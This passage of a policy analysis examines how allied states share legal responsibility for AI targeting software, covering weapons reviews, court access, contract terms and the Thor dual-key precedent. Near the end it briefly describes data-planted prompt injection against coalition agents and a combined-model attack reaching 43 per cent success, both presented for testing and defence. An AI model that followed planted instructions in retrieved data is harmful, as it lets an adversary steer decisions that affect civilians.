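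The act must also be one that would be wrongful if B committed it. The two states need not be parties to the same treaty, as long as their obligations have the same content. This matters for alliances with the United States, which has not ratified Additional Protocol I but accepts that customary law forbids attacks on civilians.

The law is much less settled on what B must have known or wanted. Article 16 requires "knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act". The commission's commentary also requires B to have given its help "with a view to facilitating" that act. Most governments have never said which version they accept.

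Supporters of the knowledge test argue that a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act should be responsible whatever its motive. In their view, a state that sells bombs to a government it knows will use them on civilians is to blame even if it only wanted the money. They add that customary criminal law already punishes individuals who knowingly help with a crime, so it would be strange to convict an official but hold that official's state blameless.

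Supporters of the intent test reply that Article 16 covers every breach of international law, from torture to trade violations. States often cooperate with partners that have poor records, for instance against terrorism, and supporters argue that a broad rule could discourage useful help. They also doubt that states would accept a looser test.

The drafters were also divided. United Nations records of their debates show that one member called intent an aggravating circumstance that nobody should have to prove, while another speaker, at an earlier meeting, thought it was enough to show that one state had helped another. The International Court of Justice did not choose between these views in 2007, in a case about Serbia's help to the Bosnian Serb forces that committed genocide at Srebrenica. It held that complicity required at least awareness of the killers' genocidal intent, and found no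 proof that Serbia had been clearly aware of that intent when it supplied the aid.

Milanovic considers the choice between knowledge and intent a false one. On his reading, an assisting state is responsible if it wanted to help another state commit the wrongful act, or if it was practically certain both that the other state would commit the act and that its own help would contribute. Being aware of a risk is not enough, nor is it enough that the assisting state should have known. This is probably the most workable reading for software, because an ally's engineers will rarely want a strike to kill civilians but may know that it will.

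### If B knew that the software was defective

If B's engineers had discovered that the update confused clinics with command posts and had not told A, that alone probably wouldn't satisfy Milanovic's test, since B could expect A's staff to notice ambulances. The case against B would be much stronger if B also saw from A's logs that commanders approved every recommendation within two minutes without checking.

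The number of strikes matters. If one in 100 recommended targets is a clinic and the errors are independent, the chance that A attacks at least one clinic is about 10 per cent after it approves 10 targets without checking them, and more than 99 per cent after 500. B could be practically certain that A would attack a clinic without knowing which one or when. The law is unclear on whether that is enough to make B responsible for a particular strike, but it would be odd if B could avoid responsibility by showing that it didn't know which clinic A would attack.

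Boutin describes a similar case in which one state supplies AI-generated targets that still need verification, and its partner attacks them without proper human approval. The supplier becomes responsible once it is aware of what its partner is doing, for instance because mistakes keep recurring.

It may be hard to show that the right people in B knew. A state knows things only through its officials, and Milanovic looks mainly at those who decide on the help or provide it. A junior engineer might know about the defect while the officer who releases the update does not. B would not be responsible under Article 16 just because its officials failed to ask questions. But if the ministry had told its engineers to stop collecting error reports so that nobody would learn of the problem, Milanovic would treat this wilful blindness like knowledge. He cites Moynihan (2016), who wrote a guide for governments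 considering military assistance, among the scholars who would extend Article 16 to wilful blindness.

The rule also has a gap, because B can assist a wrongful act only if A commits one. Suppose A's commander had made every feasible check and still missed the hidden defect. On Pacholska's view, A would have made an honest mistake and broken no rule, so B would have assisted no wrongful act. Although B was the state most at fault, it would escape Article 16 because it had not told A about the defect.

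Other duties might fill part of this gap. Boutin argues that a state must design, train and test military AI so that the AI can comply with the law, and that a state that fails to do so can be responsible even before anybody is harmed. This is an interpretation of general duties, including the promise in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for them. Boutin and Milanovic also read the law of armed conflict as setting a lower threshold for responsibility for helping a partner's violations than Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility does. The United States disputes that Article 1 of the Conventions creates legal duties concerning other states' conduct, so arguments based on it would be hardest to use against the ally that supplies most of the software.

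The case against B is weakest if B wrote some code years earlier, handed it over and left the project. A flaw in that code might still contribute to a strike, but B would be responsible only if it was practically certain, when it handed the code over, that A would use it unlawfully. If B still hosts the program or sends updates, it assists A again each time, and its knowledge at that point counts.

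### When both states are responsible

Article 47 applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, as would be the case if a joint targeting cell carried out the strike. The injured state, C, could then claim against either A or B but could not recover more than its total loss. If B had only assisted, A would be responsible for the strike and B only to the extent of its help.

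The table applies these rules to different versions of the example.

| Facts | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| B supplied images and an update but knew of no defect | Responsible for the strike | Probably not responsible |
| B knew of the defect and knew that A did not check | Responsible for the strike | Probably responsible for aid or assistance |
| B's soldiers ran the program under B's orders | Responsible for the strike | Responsible for any breach by its soldiers |
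| B's soldiers worked under A's exclusive control | Responsible for the strike and for the soldiers' conduct | Not responsible for the soldiers' conduct |
| A joint cell under both governments ordered the strike | Responsible for the strike | Responsible for the strike |
| B only wrote code years earlier | Responsible for the strike | Very probably not responsible |
| A made every feasible check, but B had hidden a defect | Possibly no breach | Possibly responsible for poor development, but not for assistance if A committed no breach |

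### What a weapons review can catch

State A could have found the defect before the strike through a weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires this review of any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

Britain, Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, which requires legal reviews of weapons. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not, although Pentagon policy also requires such reviews. All three GCAP partners therefore have the treaty duty, as do two of the three AUKUS partners. Neither partner in the proposed American initiative with Israel would have had it.

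A program that only recommends targets less clearly needs a review. It fires nothing, and if every source of information for an attack needed one, a state might have to review its maps and weather forecasts. Boutin argues that such software can nevertheless be a "means or method of warfare". The argument is persuasive for a program that nominates or ranks targets, because that program changes how a force chooses what to attack, but it would be hard to extend to one that only stores maps.

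A could learn a good deal about the program without B's source code. It could run the program on its own labelled pictures and count how many clinics, schools and homes were flagged. It could repeat the test with poor images or a broken connection, and see whether officers had time to question the results. It would be harder for A to find out what B's training images had left out, or which rare combination of features produced a false alert. If A's testers had known that the training data lacked clinics with radio masts, they could have tested the program on pictures of them.

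If B refused to share such information, A would still have to do its own checks. Boutin argues that secrecy and technical complexity do not remove a buyer's duty to question its supplier and test the product. A's lawyers could approve the program only for the conditions they had tested, or reject it.

Article 36 doesn't mention updates. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, advises states to review a weapon again after a modification that alters its function. Retraining a model may make it much more dangerous without changing its stated function. A full legal review of every version of software that changes weekly would be impractical, but A could run the same test on each version and decide beforehand which results would require a new review.

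Suppose A tests the program on 1,000 pictures of civilian buildings. The old version wrongly flags 10 of them and the new one flags 40. If the program scans 5,000 civilian buildings a day, false alerts will rise from about 50 to 200. A's lawyers may have approved the old version because staff had time to check every alert by hand, and they would no longer have that time. A new review would also make sense if the update added a new type of target, if A moved the program to different terrain, or if somebody removed a human check. A version that flagged 11 buildings might need only a note in the file. The AUKUS partners have retrained models during flights, so they would have to agree on such limits before take-off.

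### Who could face a criminal trial

State responsibility can lead to compensation but not to prison sentences. To convict A's commander of the war crime of attacking civilians, prosecutors would have to prove intent, and carelessness about a drone picture probably wouldn't be enough. More senior officers can be guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to act. That rule is of little use if the subordinate's mistake was careless but not criminal.

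Military discipline is a more likely result than criminal prosecution. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US military's own investigators found breaches of the law of armed conflict but concluded that the attack was unintentional. Sixteen people faced disciplinary or administrative measures, and none faced criminal charges.

B's engineer would be even harder to convict. Milanovic notes that the statute of the International Criminal Court requires a helper to act with the purpose of facilitating the crime, while customary criminal law requires only knowledge. Under either standard, the engineer can be guilty of helping only if someone else committed a crime. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) observe in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* that concerns about accountability for errors persist even though such tools remain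 under human oversight.

### Why the victims may have no court

The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, so the families of those killed at the clinic would have to persuade C to sue. The court could hear the case only against a state that had accepted its jurisdiction.

The International Court of Justice also refuses to decide a case if it would first have to judge the conduct of a state that is not taking part. The rule comes from a 1954 case in which Italy claimed Albanian gold as compensation for a wrong it said Albania had committed, and the court declined to rule because Albania was not a party. If B had accepted the court's jurisdiction and A had not, C could not easily sue B for assisting A, because the judges would first have to find that A's strike was unlawful.

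An injured state might find it easier to sue a state that shared command in a joint targeting cell than one that only supplied the software. In 1992 the International Court of Justice let Nauru sue Australia over phosphate mining, although Australia had administered the island together with Britain and New Zealand. The court held that it could examine Australia's responsibility without first ruling on that of the other two.

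The families could try national courts instead. In C's courts, A and B could claim immunity. The International Court of Justice upheld this defence in 2012, when it ruled that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by allowing claims over crimes by German forces in the Second World War. This immunity does not protect a state in its own courts, and the Hawija families have been able to sue the Netherlands in Dutch courts. But national law can block such claims too. For example, the main American law on suing the federal government excludes claims arising from the combat activities of its forces in wartime.

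Suing B in its own courts for its help would again raise the problem of judging a state that is not a party to the case. In 2014 an English appeal court refused to hear a challenge by Noor Khan, a Pakistani whose father had died in an American drone strike. Khan questioned whether British intelligence staff could lawfully pass location data to the CIA, but the judges thought that a ruling for him would in effect condemn the United States. In 2010, however, an Australian court let a claim go ahead from Mamdouh Habib, an Australian who said that his government had been complicit in his torture in foreign custody, partly by sharing information.

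In July 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dismissed a complaint by two Yemenis that Germany let the United States use its air base at Ramstein to relay signals for drone strikes. The judges accepted that Germany might in some circumstances have to protect people abroad, but they saw too little sign that the United States was systematically breaking international law. The ruling leaves some room for a claim against B if B kept supplying updates after a long series of unlawful strikes.

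Secrecy could defeat even a claim that a court was willing to hear. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, sought testimony for a Polish investigation into a suspected CIA prison in Poland. In 2022 the US Supreme Court let the American government withhold that testimony, accepting that confirming a foreign partner's role could damage the trust that intelligence cooperation depends on. The clinic families would face a similar obstacle, because a court in A could order its own defence ministry to produce the strike logs but could not compel B to hand over the test reports that showed what B's engineers knew.

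## Proposals for keeping the decision national

A court can rule on a strike only after it has happened, and the families in the clinic example might never find a court that will hear their case. Other proposals would change how allies design, test and contract for shared software before anyone uses it. Most have not been put into practice, but the Pentagon's break with the AI company Anthropic in 2026 partly tested the proposal that a state should be able to replace any model it depends on.

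### A replaceable model inside a national system

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) defines decision sovereignty as a state's control over six things: which outputs may inform which actions, how work is divided among models, when versions change, what the software refuses to do, what it records, and who gives final approval. A commander can have final approval without controlling any of the other five.

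Wei and Shu write about commercial suppliers, but an allied ministry that supplied a model could influence users in much the same ways. The ministry could build refusals into the model, alter it in an update, withdraw it or keep its workings hidden. Wei and Shu also describe a slower effect, in which staff come to expect only what the dominant model does well.

Their remedy is to surround the supplier's model with software that the state owns. If a Danish headquarters used a partner's model to examine the suspected ammunition depot from the warehouse example, their design would work roughly like this:

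1. **Input.** Danish software takes in the drone footage and records its source and reliability.
2. **Analysis.** The partner's model returns a result in a fixed format, such as "ammunition depot, 0.80". It cannot send an order to anyone.
3. **Routing.** Danish software decides whether a second model should look at the footage, and switches to a fallback if the first model is unavailable.
4. **Policy.** Danish rules apply. One might hold back any building near a school until somebody has seen a recent picture.
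5. **Approval.** An officer sees which model, version and rules produced the result and can reject it. Only an authorised commander can turn it into an order.
6. **Records.** The system logs all of this, so that staff can investigate a mistake or return to an earlier version.

The policy layer is the most useful part because if the rule about schools existed only in the supplier's model, a state that lost the supplier would also lose the rule. But a national rule still depends on the state to uphold it. At Minab, for example, officials reportedly dismissed repeated warnings on their own country's platform.

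Wei and Shu propose that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. A headquarters could test this in a drill by disconnecting the model for a day and counting how many targets staff processed and how many they got wrong. The paper proposes an architecture but reports no such drill or any other experiment. Wei and Shu also keep the design's inner workings secret, so outsiders can't build and test the same system from the paper.

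Replacing a model is also harder than the common format makes it look. Suppose the old model is right nine times in ten when it gives a score of 0.80, and the new one only seven times in ten. A Danish rule that passes everything above 0.75 would pass these alerts from either model, so the share of false alerts at that score would triple after the switch. Denmark would need its own labelled pictures to find this out and raise the threshold.

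A design for Brazil's armed forces, *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), also requires human approval before any recommendation that could affect weapons. The software must justify each recommendation with a trail back to the data. In a coalition, that trail would help an officer only if the ally holding the data let the officer see it.

### How the Pentagon replaced a model

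Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes" and in February 2026 designated the company a supply chain risk. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

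*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that about 90 per cent of the work had by then moved to other models, and that the Maven Smart System had switched months earlier. The Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August but took longer because several systems contained Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which cites the BBC's coverage. The BBC story, which Prensa Libre carried in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), reported the end of Claude's use in early October, more than seven months after the designation.

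Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He gave no error rates, and he was defending his own department's decision.

The episode is decent evidence that a platform like Maven can keep working after losing a model, but the Pentagon could choose among several American companies and go on using Claude in some systems while it switched. A small ally might not have those advantages. If one ally withdrew a recognition model trained on its own secret radar recordings, the ally using it might have no replacement to buy and no time to look for one.

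### National systems that report to a coalition system

AI models are harder to replace and test when they work as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and pass tasks to one another. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 published testing practices, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and found that they rest on eight assumptions that hold less well for AI agents. One is that a system stays the same until somebody formally changes it, but an agent with a memory can behave differently next week even if nobody has updated it.

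One of their scenarios is an invented coalition in which each country runs its own agent system under its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and approval procedures. A coordinating system combines the national systems' reports, such as a British one on a suspected drone workshop, to support decisions that each country takes through its own chain of command. The reports consist partly of natural-language summaries instead of fixed data fields, and a summary can leave out what a commander in another country needs to know.

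| What the British record contains | What the summary says | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent confidence | "A drone workshop" | The coordinating system treats a guess as a fact |
| Last picture nine days old | No date | Nobody asks for a new picture |
| British rules require a picture from the same day | "Valid target under national rules" | A partner takes this for British approval |
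| Source is one American intercept | "Allied reporting" | An American report on the same intercept looks like independent confirmation |

Richard and colleagues warn that an error can seem more authoritative each time one agent passes it to another. Reports that are sound on their own can also contradict each other when combined. An agent may treat text it retrieves as an instruction, so an enemy who planted a sentence in one country's data might influence the whole coalition's picture of the situation.

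Testing each national system separately would miss much of this. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two models and got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time. Attacking either model alone had worked less than 3 per cent of the time. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it supports their view that allies should test the combined system and reconsider its approval whenever a country joins or leaves.

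Richard and colleagues suggest that testers could plant a known error in one country's summary and trace how far it travels. Testers could also keep a frozen copy of the approved system, feed it some of the real inputs, and see whether the live system has begun to answer differently. Software that checks messages between agents would catch a malformed report, but not a well-formed one that is wrong. Richard and colleagues did not run these tests. Their evidence comes from documents and about a dozen interviews, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems.

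*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for lost restrictions. "Relationship contracts" between national systems would record each country's caveats, and a separate record would let an inquiry establish who authorised an engagement and on what data. The British rule about same-day pictures could then be passed on as a separate entry that no summary could omit. Some caveats depend on judgement and need a sentence of explanation, so the format should allow for both separate entries and written explanations.

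### What allies could put in an agreement

Even with a good design, a state needs the legal right to open, change or keep its partner's software. Wei and Shu point out that American purchasing guidance already stresses the right to return to an earlier version and to evaluate a new one before use. Allies could put similar terms in a contract with a company or a treaty between governments. Each term in the table addresses a problem that has already occurred or that current arrangements leave unresolved.

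| Term | What it would require | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | A third party holds the code and model weights and releases them if support stops | The US Army could not get the Iron Dome code it needed |
| Inspection and modification | National engineers may test, retrain and change the model | F-35 partners need American engineers to change the aircraft's code |
| National hosting | The state runs the system on its own computers | Washington cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images within days |
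| Notice before updates | The supplier delivers new versions early, and the state may keep the old one | An ally's retraining could make a shared AUKUS model worse over different terrain |
| Preserved logs | Each state keeps its own copy of what the system recommended and who approved it | The Dutch ministry said it had overwritten its Hawija footage, then found it |
| Joint inquiry | Investigators from each state get named records by a fixed date | The Netherlands waited almost four months for the finished American report on Hawija |
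| Exit terms | The agreement lists what a departing state keeps and how long support continues | The GCAP treaty does not settle what a departing partner may take |

A state needs fewer of these rights if it relies less on its ally. The Marine Corps, for example, kept American command software in its version of Iron Dome.

Escrow is the hardest of these terms to get right for AI. Code and weights would let a state run the model, but the state would also need the training tools and suitable data to update it. The state could check the deposit once a year by rebuilding the model from it and comparing the result with the version in use. The release condition should be something anyone can verify, such as 60 days without an update, because the partners would argue over what counted as a "serious dispute". Location also matters, because an escrow company in the supplier's country might have to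 obey that country's export ban.

Two weeks' notice of each update would give a state time to compare the old and new versions on its own images. An urgent correction might need a shorter notice period, with the right to return to the old version afterwards. The agreement should spell out these details, because a general promise, like the one Britain obtained on the F-35, leaves room for later refusals.

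The partners should agree on the terms of an inquiry before any strike, because afterwards each government has a reason to delay. The terms could cover the software version, the test reports, the warnings and the names of those who dismissed the warnings. If an intelligence agency refused to release a source, a small panel of security-cleared members from each country could read it. Precise terms make a breach harder to deny, although they cannot force a determined ally to comply.

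### Two keys for one missile

Britain and the United States once had a stronger safeguard than a contract, because neither was supposed to be able to launch a shared weapon alone. Under the UK government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958) on Thor, an American nuclear missile, Britain would own and operate the missiles, the United States would keep control of the warheads, and the two governments would decide jointly on any launch. Either side could leave the agreement after five years on six months' notice.

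Two days after the signing, the defence minister, Duncan Sandys, told Parliament that the decision required both governments, "not military commanders" (Hansard, 1958). That June, a *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958) provided for the two leaders to speak to each other personally. Jones (2024) explains in *A matter of joint decision* that pressure from Parliament had helped bring about these consultation procedures.

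*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the arrangement worked at the launch sites. Britain had 60 Thor missiles with a range of 1,500 miles. The squadrons received orders through separate British and American channels. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Unlike the holder of a red card, either officer could stop the attack altogether by not turning the key.

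The need for speed soon weakened this separation. The allies had first planned to store the warheads away from the missiles, which meant preparing a Thor would take 24 to 57 hours. But British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a Soviet attack, and after a decision in May 1960 the warheads were kept on the missiles. Crews could then launch within 15 minutes, but this left the American key as almost the only American control.

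The key was not foolproof either. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers then corrected the fault on all the missiles. Twigge and Scott think it just possible that British crews could have armed their missiles alone in a crisis. They consider it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in each launch.

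Communication was another weak point. The head of Bomber Command, Sir Kenneth Cross, recalled that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 he could not reach the Air Ministry or the American bomber headquarters. One of his senior officers gave a very different account. If Cross was right, the two-key system could have prevented a launch, but the allies might not have been able to act together in time.

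The dual-key arrangement suited Thor because the governments expected to make one major decision about targets planned in advance. A mistaken launch could have killed millions, so even a harmful delay was worth accepting. A conventional air campaign involves hundreds of smaller decisions a day, and a rocket launcher may move while a second government considers the evidence. In air and missile defence, waiting for the second key could let the attack through.

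American officials recognised this problem even with nuclear weapons. In June 1959 the US Department of Defense (1959) proposed arming British fighters with Genie, an American nuclear rocket for shooting down bombers. Air defence had to be ready for instant use, so the two governments would agree beforehand on rules for declaring an aircraft hostile. British authorities would apply the rules, and a senior American commander would confirm the result. The Pentagon was therefore proposing a decision by military commanders for this faster weapon, sixteen months after Sandys had ruled out such a decision.

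A two-key system also makes the decision joint rather than national. Britain could stop the United States from launching the Thor missiles, but could not launch them itself without American consent. A second key gives little protection against bad information, because both officers might approve the same wrong target.

The idea would probably work better for software updates than for strikes, because updates are much rarer and most can wait a few days. Each country could set its drones to load a new version only after its own laboratory had digitally signed it. The AUKUS partners have retrained models during flights, so they would need an automatic test or a limit on what could change before the next landing.

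### What independence costs

A country's sign-off on shared software is a meaningful check only if the country has its own testers, laboratory and labelled images. Three allies that each maintain these would duplicate much of the work. Smaller countries could share the cost, as Britain and Australia do at their F-35 laboratory in Florida, but they would depend on each other.

Checks also delay updates. If the partners issue a new version every week and a country tests each one for four days, its forces spend more than half of each week one version behind. That may be acceptable for a model that recognises tanks, but it is dangerous for one that has to recognise a drone the enemy introduced that week.

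Giving allies the right to inspect each other's models exposes secrets as well as faults. A country that wants to examine its partner's model will probably have to let the partner examine its own, and each extra copy gives spies another target. Intelligence agencies might respond by withholding their best data, which would make the shared model worse for everyone.

Separate versions can also weaken interoperability. If a British drone flags a lorry as a rocket launcher and an Australian one does not, somebody at the joint headquarters has to decide which classification to accept. Wei and Shu argue that allies can use different models as long as they record sources, restrictions, logs and approvals in compatible ways. This is a reasonable compromise, although the allies would still have to agree on what a score of 0.80 means.

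Some analysts think these costs are a reason for allies to build more together. In *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration*, a paper for the German Marshall Fund (GMF), Kliman (2026) argues that modern war requires large numbers of cheap weapons that work together and use AI to find targets. No ally has everything this requires. The United States has capital and start-ups, Germany has skilled industrial workers, and Ukraine has experience using such weapons. American investors supplied more than a third of the nearly $9 billion invested in European defence technology companies in 2025. Conflicting national standards on AI could split this market into "silos of technology and capital".

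Kliman acknowledges the risk of dependence and advises each government to decide which kinds of sovereignty it must protect fully and which it can share. The paper distinguishes five kinds: political, industrial, data, operational and procurement. A country might, for example, accept foreign factories but insist on the right to retrain its own models.

The paper also recommends that allies first agree on AI standards for uses further from lethal force, such as logistics, cyber defence and processing surveillance data. Logistics is a sensible place to begin, but surveillance data is much closer to lethal force than the paper implies, because software that processes drone footage can also pick out the lorry or building that a commander is later asked to strike.
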